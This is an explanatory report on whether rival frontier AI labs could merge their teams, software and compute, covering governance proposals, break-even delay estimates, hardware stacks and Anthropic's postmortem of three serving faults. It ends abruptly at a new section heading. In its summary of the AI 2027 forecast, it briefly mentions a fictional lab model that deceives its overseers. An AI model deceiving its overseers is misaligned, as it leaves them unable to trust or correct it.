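# The technical feasibility of merging rival AI labs' teams, codebases and compute

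## What a frontier AI lab consists of and what merging several would mean

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These labs compete with one another, and each has its own researchers, software and supply of computer chips. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would consolidate several of them under one management. Much of the debate about these proposals concerns law and power, but consolidation also raises the engineering question of whether organisations that developed separately can run as one, and how much time they would lose in merging.

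In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One would have an international agency inspect AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Another would merge the leading labs. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who about ten years earlier had suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries run jointly. In the third, a single company reaches self-improving AI first and uses the resulting wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning it cuts its rivals off from the chips they need.

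All of this is second-hand and comes from people The Information did not name. There were two of them, according to *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a summary by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Altman reportedly preferred the inspection agency and said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push. The retellings differ on the merger. Infobae describes a fusion of the main labs into one organisation. In Inc. Russia's version, the labs either merge or work under a common body, which supplies models to member countries. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* likewise has them merging or routing their research through a consortium. These arrangements would require very different engineering work, since labs that only work under a common body can leave their software unchanged.

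Hassabis now proposes something milder, which would not involve merging any labs. Axios reported in July, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wants a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers. Labs would hand over new models for safety tests up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

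Other plans and forecasts have included mergers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues, suggested that governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of". In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the state. A core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site.

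*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, calls on mid-sized economies ("bridge powers") to pool chips, researchers and data and build their own frontier models. This would combine national resources but leave the existing American labs as they are. It therefore avoids much of the difficulty of merging labs, because a new developer can choose one set of software from the start.

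Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively ranks an international project above the other feasible ways to govern the approach to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But it also expresses reservations about the novelty of such a regime, bureaucratic decision-making and the concentration of power.

### The parts of a lab

Abecassis and colleagues name compute, talent and data as the core inputs of frontier development. That list is fair for a developer starting from nothing, but merging labs would also bring their existing training stacks and trained models. Rival labs are most likely to be incompatible in these two areas.

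Compute means accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A lab runs them in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single job. Abecassis and colleagues put the German supercomputer Jupiter at 24,000 GPUs and expect each of five planned European "gigafactories" to hold more than 100,000 chips by 2027. They also reproduce a projection in which the cost of the world's leading cluster rises from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028.

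The training stack is all the software between a researcher's idea and the chips. The top layer is the code that defines the model. Below it, other software loads data, compiles the code into instructions for the hardware, runs the network, and restarts failed jobs. The bottom layer consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation and are tuned to one type of accelerator. Attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to the others, commonly has its own kernel. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU will not run as is on a Google TPU, so engineers have to write a new one, or have a compiler generate it and accept the resulting speed.

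Most training data is public text from the internet. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the expensive part is the data experts are paid to write and label, which companies usually generate privately and keep to themselves. The trained model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A lab can copy the weights quickly, but they are useless without the code that specifies what each number does.

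A lab also consists of its people, who hold much of its tacit knowledge, which is know-how they have not written down and sometimes cannot. For example, they may know which warning signs in a training run matter or which odd line of code prevents a crash. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They are right to hedge this claim, since one company's difficulties can have many causes.

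### One model from first experiment to daily use

To build a new model, a lab's researchers first train many small versions that each differ in one respect, such as a new form of attention or a different mix of code and prose, and check which changes help. They keep the changes whose benefit seems to hold as the models get bigger. Much of a lab's compute can go into these trials, and much of its private knowledge comes from them, including a long record of changes that did not help.

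Before the large run starts, the lab chooses a tokenizer, the fixed scheme for splitting text into units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The choice is hard to reverse because the model's weights come to depend on it.

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

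No single chip could train a frontier model in a useful time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, all active on every token, would therefore need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. If 50,000 accelerators each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would last about 69 days.

Throughout those weeks the chips have to stay synchronized. In the simplest arrangement, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average the weight changes they have computed, so that every copy is updated identically. This exchange, called collective communication, happens repeatedly during a run, and a slow group delays all the others. Some hardware will also fail in any run of this size, so the stack regularly saves the training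 state, and engineers restart from the last save. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce projections that the leading training run will cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028.

A pretrained model continues text well but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike pretraining, RL requires the cluster to produce enormous numbers of attempts as well as learn from them. The lab also needs a stock of tasks, safe places to run them, and scorers that are hard to fool.

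Finally, the lab runs the trained model to answer requests, which is called inference. Inference has its own kernels and its own engineers, who focus on the cost and speed of each answer. Abecassis and colleagues note that the cost of inference grows with the number of users, while the cost of training does not. Three merged labs could therefore, in principle, pay for one large training run instead of three. But their customers would still send as many requests as before, so the merger would not free the chips that serve them. The overall gain from pooling would have to be calculated.

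The stages also constrain when labs could merge their work. A model's weights are tied to one tokenizer and architecture, the fastest kernels are written for one make of chip, and RL starts from the pretrained model. Swapping any of these mid-run is risky. The natural time to join two labs' work is between model generations, and even then each lab would have to keep its existing products running on its old stack.

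### Five depths of integration

"Merging" can therefore mean anything from adopting a common rulebook to sharing a codebase. This range divides into five levels of integration, according to how much the labs share.

| Depth | What the labs share | What each lab keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Standards, outside tests, incident reporting | Its owner and everything it runs |
| One owner with separate labs | Ownership and top management | Its teams, stack, data, models and chips |
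| Pooled compute | The accelerators as well | Its teams, stack, data and models |
| Shared data and models | Datasets, weights and model outputs as well | Its teams and stack |
| One team with one training stack | Everything | Nothing of its own |

Rival labs are already working on an arrangement that would share only rules. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would set benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and support the testing of models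 before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The founders had yet to agree whether SAFA should test models itself. Infobae calls it a reduced version of the merger idea, which is a stretch because SAFA, as described, would not transfer any chips, data or code between labs.

Google owned Google Brain and DeepMind as separate labs for years before merging them in 2023. An owner of separate labs can move money between them and settle disputes, and each lab's researchers can keep using the tools they know.

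The main advantage that Abecassis and colleagues claim for their partnership is pooled compute. Members would coordinate public supercomputers and planned data centres whose combined capacity could support a frontier model. If American labs pooled their compute, they would have a mixed fleet of accelerators of several makes or generations. A lab whose software runs well only on TPUs would gain little from access to another lab's GPUs.

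Under the same blueprint, members would, for example, split the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it. They could also share pretraining, which presumably means paying once for a common base model that each then develops separately. Existing labs could do something similar by exchanging weights or by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets a lab learn from a rival's model without adopting the rival's code.

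The core research team Aschenbrenner envisions, a few hundred people at one secure location with one enormous cluster, comes closest to one team with one training stack. He also allows for a looser arrangement, in which the government's relationship with the labs could resemble the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, contractors that keep their own engineers and methods. Press accounts of the "Demis plan" are consistent with almost any row of the table below the top one.

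The order is for convenience, and real deals may not follow it. For instance, two companies with different owners may license data to each other without sharing any chips.

### Going faster, or slower under supervision

People who want a merger want it for one of two reasons, and the reasons call for different tests of success.

One purpose of a merger is speed. Aschenbrenner wants to "bundle Western efforts", gathering the best scientists and every available GPU to beat authoritarian states to superintelligence. Abecassis and colleagues want bridge powers to catch up with a frontier that none of them could reach alone. A merger for this purpose fails if it interrupts work for longer than the break-even delay, which is the longest interruption it could cause before cancelling the gain from pooled compute. Short timelines make this test harder to pass. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the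 Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says he thinks artificial general intelligence, with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is "probably only a few short years away". If he is right, a year spent rewriting software would use up much of the time in which a merger could matter.

The other reason to merge the labs is control. According to Infobae, a merger is meant to end the competition that gives them an incentive to release ever more powerful systems without enough safety checks. For this purpose, losing a year might be acceptable or even welcome, but somebody with authority must know about every large training run and be able to stop it. Developers outside the merger would keep working, so the merged project could lose only about as much time as its lead over the best of them. Meta may well be one of these outsiders, since ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,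 has rejected industry-wide coordination even on safety standards.

How deeply the labs would need to merge also depends on the aim. A merger for speed must at least pool compute, since most of the hoped-for gain comes from the extra chips, but a merger for control may need much less. Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown while every lab kept its own stack. In its 2023 post, OpenAI suggested either a joint project or an agreed limit on the yearly growth of AI capability to achieve the same coordination.

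Aschenbrenner would object that regulation is too slow when the situation changes every week, and that only a single chain of command could make the necessary decisions in time. He may be right about the chain of command, but it does not obviously require a single codebase, since a common owner could order three separate labs to pause on the same afternoon. The better argument for merging the labs more fully is that separate labs under one owner might keep competing for chips and prestige, which a pause order would not stop.

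Aschenbrenner's Project is supposed both to win the race and to let the West "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. Separate labs cannot use their lead this way unless they coordinate, and a merger would provide that coordination. But if the merger also delayed progress by six months, the lead available for safety work would shrink by six months.

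## What calculations and scenarios say pooling would gain

The more the labs would gain by pooling their chips, the longer a merger could take and still be worthwhile. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses this gain but doesn't quantify it. Forethought reasons that a single project with all Western compute could speed up American development and widen the lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might also centralise its own efforts, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

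Forethought does not say which of these effects would be larger. It calls the piece a rough research note and tentatively concludes against centralisation because of the danger of concentrated power. Its list of possible slowdowns omits the time needed to combine different software and teams.

### How much compute one project could gather

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much compute a national project could have if the US government started one, took over most private AI chips, and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips to perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run.

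Berg and Ho then checked this estimate against Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend, the US would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a unit of computing power, by the end of 2027. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of trend. A training run of that size would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

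Consolidation accounts for only about half of the two years. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which would bring larger runs forward by about a year. This lower estimate assumes that the government cannot speed up the power supply and that the largest run uses the same share of the project's chips as before.

Even a year is probably an overestimate for a merger of labs, because Berg and Ho count AI chips across the whole country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and recommender systems, such as the one behind Instagram's feed, probably used much of the rest. A government might requisition those chips, but the labs could not bring them into a merger.

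Private companies have already raised more money than Berg and Ho's project would have had. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. An Apollo-sized budget would be about a quarter of that. Berg and Ho assumed ample political support and did not account for the effect of such a large order on chip prices, so their figure is best read as an upper limit.

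In AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story, the US government pools compute by force. In August 2027 officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to give trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab. In one of the story's two endings, the president does so in November. Five American rivals effectively shut down their AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. Its Chinese competitor has 10%. OpenBrain needs the extra compute because it has shut down its best model, which was deceiving its overseers, and trained a safer but weaker one.

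The compute figures come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025). Dean assumed that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and that the leading company's share would also grow, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. The forecast of chip production has been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected a cumulative 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million.

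The scenario is much weaker evidence about integration. By December, a month after the transfer, OpenBrain has a fivefold compute advantage over China, and nobody in the story spends time adapting software to the acquired chips. This may be reasonable because AI in the story has been better than the best human programmers since March. Labs that merged before such AI existed would have to rely on their engineers and on weaker AI tools.

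### The break-even delay

A simple formula converts a gain in compute into time. Suppose that N equal labs can each carry out a training run of size C today, and that this size grows by a factor g every year. After t years, one lab on its own can carry out a run of size C × gᵗ. If the labs merge and lose D years in doing so, their joint run has size N × C × gᵗ⁻ᴰ. The two runs are equal when g to the power D equals N, which gives

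D = ln N / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. D is the break-even delay in years. It is simply the time that one lab would need to grow N-fold without merging.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current estimates, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The latest update left the estimate unchanged. With g = 5, four labs would gain about 10 months by pooling, and three would gain about 8 months. There are also reasons to consider lower values of g.

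| Yearly growth in the largest runs (g) | Basis | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Top of the interval | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 9.3 months |
| 5 | Central estimate | 5.2 months | 8.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 4 | Bottom of the interval | 6.0 months | 9.5 months | 12.0 months |
| 3.6 | Runs stop getting longer | 6.5 months | 10.4 months | 13.1 months |
| 2.5 | Growth only as fast as chip sales | 9.1 months | 14.4 months | 18.2 months |

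The value of 3.6 reflects a limit on how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. Frontier runs may reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4).

The last row of the table uses the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Labs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, or by moving chips from other work to training. Epoch AI thinks moving chips to training could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two. After that, growth may slow, and pooling would be worth more months of waiting because a lab would gain less in each month.

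Berg and Ho's estimate fits the formula: a gain of four or five times equals 10 to 14 months of growth at four or five times a year. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's compute rises 2.5-fold, which equals nine months of growth at Dean's rate of 3.4 times a year.

These results are thresholds. Four labs would lose by merging at every growth rate in the table if the merger took two years, and gain at every rate if it took three months. Judging which duration is realistic requires evidence of how long actual mergers have taken, which this kind of calculation can't provide.

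### Adjusting for real labs

The labs differ in size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Together the five have 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At fivefold growth, that makes the break-even delay about 9 months, compared with 12 for five equal labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are already working on a joint standards body, together have 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone, which makes the delay 7 months. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

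If the aim is to move the frontier, the gain from pooling should be measured against the largest lab, since that lab could have carried out the biggest run without a merger. Smaller labs have far more to gain. Pooling with the other four would give SpaceXAI ten times its present compute, which is worth about 17 months. The labs that are behind would therefore probably be keener on a merger than the leader.

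Inference doesn't change the ratio if every lab devotes the same share of its compute to it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If every lab did the same, each would bring half as many chips to the joint project but would also have had half as many for its own research, so the ratio would still be N.

The ratio changes only if the labs use different shares of their chips for inference. Suppose three labs have equal total compute, but the strongest uses half of its chips for inference while the others use two thirds. Their joint research compute would be 2.3 times that of the strongest lab, and the break-even delay would fall from 8 months to about 6. An emergency project could also free more chips by shutting down its products, but a single lab could do that without merging.

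A larger problem is that labs also progress by finding better algorithms, and a merger that interrupted research would lose some of that progress too. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of compute every year. With fivefold growth in compute, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. The break-even delay would then be only 6 months for four labs and 5 months for three.

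The formula is also too harsh in treating the lost time as permanent. Chip deliveries would continue during a merger, so a project that stopped training for a year could restart with all the chips it had received in the meantime. It would then have more compute than any member would have had alone. The merger could still produce a net gain if enough time remained to use that advantage, which is doubtful if AGI is only a few years away.

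Diminishing returns do not change the break-even point, since a given amount of compute is worth the same however a lab obtained it, but they limit the benefit of a merger that exceeds that point. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024. If fivefold growth in compute each year explained all of that rise, tripling a lab's compute would add fewer than 10 points. The true gain would be smaller, because some of the rise came from better methods.

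### Three times the researchers, less than three times the research

A merger would also combine the labs' research staff, but research would not speed up in proportion. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who train them, and everybody has more people to coordinate with.

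A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. A lab with 300 researchers has 44,850 pairs, while a merged lab with 900 has 404,550, about nine times as many. This is a worst case, because no sensible organisation has everyone talk to everyone. If the 900 worked in 30 teams of 30, and only the team leaders dealt with other teams, there would be fewer than 14,000 pairs. But that works only if the teams can agree on how their pieces of software fit together, which labs that built their software separately would have to settle first.

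Some work also has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho point out that a much larger training run needs smaller trial runs first to find what might go wrong, and these take time however much compute is available. They suggest this is one reason GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. Suppose a new model takes a year, of which four months are trial runs and final training that more staff cannot shorten. Even if tripling the staff made the other eight months of work go three times as fast, the model would still take nearly seven months. The lab would be 1.8 times as fast, and no number of extra researchers could make it more than three times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

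AI 2027 describes an extreme version of the same idea, in which OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is the labour of 15 million people, yet algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold because there is too little compute to test their ideas. The scenario assumes this compute limit, so it is not independent evidence for it. The limit also applies less to a merger, because each lab would bring its chips as well as its researchers, and compute per person would stay about the same.

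Merged labs could stop repeating one another's experiments, and the saving could be large. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Both used most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, as OpenAI had in 2024.

Suppose that three equal labs each spend 30% of their research compute on the final run and 70% on experiments and other preparation. If the merged lab needed only as many experiments as one of them ran, it could put 7.7 times as much compute into its final run as one lab alone could. The break-even delay would rise from 8 months to 15. If it needed twice as many experiments, the delay would be about 12 months.

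The 15-month figure holds only if the labs do identical experiments and a much larger run needs no additional tests, and neither is likely. Labs already learn from one another's published work and products, which leaves less duplication to remove, though how much less is hard to tell. A company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, but Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this while Z.ai's does not. Some duplication is also useful, because a second lab may succeed with an idea that the first tried badly and abandoned. Losing such second attempts is one way that fewer projects could mean less innovation, which is Forethought's worry.

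### Whether rising costs will force mergers anyway

Some people expect labs to merge whatever the engineering difficulties, because no single company will be able to pay for the next model. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The forum post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* predicts that, of about a dozen major developers, only two or three might remain within two years. According to the post, scale decides everything because rivals can copy any lab's algorithms in 6 to 12 months.

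Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that the lab with the most compute will eventually win if models keep improving quickly and at roughly the same pace, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. That would give weaker labs a reason to join forces, though Brockman speaks for the company that probably had the most compute in 2025.

A commenter on the forum post replied that a single training system might cost $200 billion to $1 trillion by 2027 to 2029. A company successful enough to justify spending $200 billion could probably finance the system alone, and a company that was not yet that successful would pause scaling, so neither would need to merge. Forethought adds that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. Antitrust law also makes it less likely that only one company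 will remain.

So far the reply looks stronger, at least for the leading labs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year. The savings from a merger look modest by comparison. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at $9.7 billion. If three labs with those costs shared one training programme instead of running three, they would save about 28% of their combined expenses.

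The pressure may increase when the leading labs can no longer take chips from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them and grow a third faster than the total supply. Within five years they would have about 80%. After that, a lab could grow faster than the supply only by getting chips from a close rival. That would not require a merger either. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI.

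## What engineering records show about running one training stack or several

The break-even calculation assumes that a merged lab could use every chip it pooled. That depends on its training stack, because the labs have built theirs around different accelerators. The evidence comes mostly from engineers describing their own systems, in technical posts by chipmakers, a detailed incident report from Anthropic and an account of one very large AI-assisted software port. These records show clearly what has to change when software moves between chips, but rarely how long the move takes at a frontier lab. The chipmakers also have an interest in making it sound easy.

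### Which labs use which chips

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced two new versions that Google designed with DeepMind. TPU 8t is for training, and 9,600 of the chips can share two petabytes of memory. TPU 8i is for inference and has more memory bandwidth to answer requests quickly. Each can also do the other's work, but less efficiently. Google presented them in April 2026, but in mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon" for customers. Customers could rent the previous generation, Ironwood.

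OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia GPUs for training and inference, according to *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). That chip, Jalapeño, only does inference. OpenAI says it is built for language models "across the industry", but no other company will use it, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*. OpenAI planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026.

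Microsoft also has an inference chip, Maia 200. Shivam reports in *AI in 2026* that by October 2026 it was handling work for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and in-house AI teams. Meta runs some of its language models, advertising and recommendation systems on TPUs, according to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026).

Anthropic has the most varied fleet of chips. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes serving Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. The postmortem covers only serving, so it doesn't show which chips Anthropic uses for training.

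A merger of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would therefore bring together at least four kinds of chip, one of which can't train models.

### What carries over at each layer

Each family of chips has its own tools at nearly every layer of the stack.

| Layer | Google TPU | Nvidia GPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for writing models | JAX, more recently PyTorch | PyTorch, also JAX | PyTorch, also JAX |
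| Compiler | XLA | TorchInductor or XLA | Neuron compiler |
| Language for custom kernels | Pallas | CUDA or Triton | NKI |
| Fast links between nearby chips | ICI | NVLink | NeuronLink |

Most AI developers write models in PyTorch, a free collection of ready-made code. Nvidia's engineers have spent years making PyTorch run fast on the company's chips through CUDA, its software platform, while Google's developers have mostly used JAX, according to Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*. A model's mathematics carries over between the two frameworks, but engineers have to translate the code. PyTorch normally carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. JAX users usually have a compiler process a whole function before running it, so engineers have to restructure code that chooses its next step based on a number it has just computed.

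XLA, the compiler for TPUs, can overlap calculations with communication between chips, and it does this best when it can analyse the whole distributed program at once. According to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), this caused trouble for PyTorch users because the thousands of processes in a typical PyTorch job run almost the same code, but one may do extra work such as logging results. Google's older tool for running PyTorch on TPUs required identical code in every process, so developers had to find and remove every small difference. Changes in text length can also force XLA to recompile, which Google was still working to fix in April 2026. This could be a problem in reinforcement learning, where attempts at a task vary in length.

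Kernels are the part of a training stack that carries over worst from one type of chip to another. Whoever writes a kernel decides which numbers to keep in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and when to fetch the next ones. The right choices depend on the size of that memory and the shape of those units, so a good GPU kernel is poorly suited to a TPU.

Hardware can influence a model's design. Attention divides its work among many heads, each of which handles a short list of numbers. Basile and colleagues often see models with heads of size 64, whereas current TPUs multiply most efficiently at 128 or 256. Engineers could pad the heads with zeros to reach 128, but this would waste half of the multiplications. To use the larger size without that waste, they would have to train a new model.

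A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers also need a sharding plan, which specifies which part of the model and data each chip holds. A good plan puts the chips that exchange the most data close together. TPUs form a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, in which each chip links directly only to its neighbours. In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, a message between the most distant chips takes 24 hops. Nvidia GPUs in the same rack communicate through switches, and a slower network connects the racks. A plan that keeps the heaviest traffic inside a rack has no exact equivalent on a torus. The plan may not even suit another chip from the same maker, since Google gave TPU 8i a new network layout called Boardfly, which more than halves the longest path between chips. Changing the plan may take only a few lines of code, but finding the fastest one requires trial runs.

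Differences in number formats are harder to notice. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that adds 1 to 256 a hundred times still gets 256, but one that adds up the hundred ones first gets 356. Compilers avoid errors this large by keeping some totals in 32 bits, but they differ in which totals they keep this way and in the order of the additions. The newest chips use even shorter numbers. The eighth-generation TPUs support a 4-bit format, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so results depend heavily on how the software scales numbers before rounding them.

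Saved models, or checkpoints, are easier to move because weights are just numbers. A model with a trillion weights would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A checkpoint for resuming training may also hold three four-byte numbers per weight, used by the program that adjusts the weights, which would bring the total to 14 terabytes. Each stack names, arranges and divides these numbers differently, so engineers write a conversion program. They can check it by giving the original and converted models the same text and comparing the outputs.

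Recovery from failures also depends on the hardware. Google wants a TPU 8t cluster to spend more than 97% of its time on useful work. To do this, the system routes data around broken links without stopping the job, and optical switches reconnect the remaining hardware after a failure. A stack that relies on these switches would need another method on a GPU cluster without them, such as spare machines and a restart from the last checkpoint. A run that needs 69 days of useful computation would take 71 days at 97% and 77 days at 90%.

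### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's postmortem describes in unusual detail what can go wrong when a lab serves one model on several platforms. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults that had overlapped in time.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could read a million tokens at once. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic made it much worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.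 Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix everywhere on 18 September.

A different fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

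The history of the compiler fault goes back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic worked around a problem in how Claude picked its next token. Claude picks from only the most probable candidates. On TPUs, the probabilities are spread over many chips, which must produce a single ranking. Claude computed the probabilities in 16 bits, but the XLA compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the program therefore sometimes ranked different tokens first, and the most probable token was dropped. In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

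But the workaround had been hiding another bug. Claude's TPU code used an approximate method to find the top candidates quickly, and the compiled version returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after that method and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. The company switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

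Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small group of servers first. The faults got through partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations missed the damage users saw. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic reported the share of requests affected only for the routing error, so it is unclear how many answers the TPU faults spoiled.

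Running a service on three hardware platforms only partly explains the episode. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers saw it as a sign of how hard such a setup is to run, but the routing error could have happened at a lab with one kind of chip, and a lab that used only TPUs would have been just as exposed to the other two faults. Adding platforms does give such faults more places to occur and makes the complaints harder to interpret. The postmortem isn't enough to measure this effect, since it covers a few bad weeks at one company and includes no comparison with a simpler system.

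### Making PyTorch run everywhere

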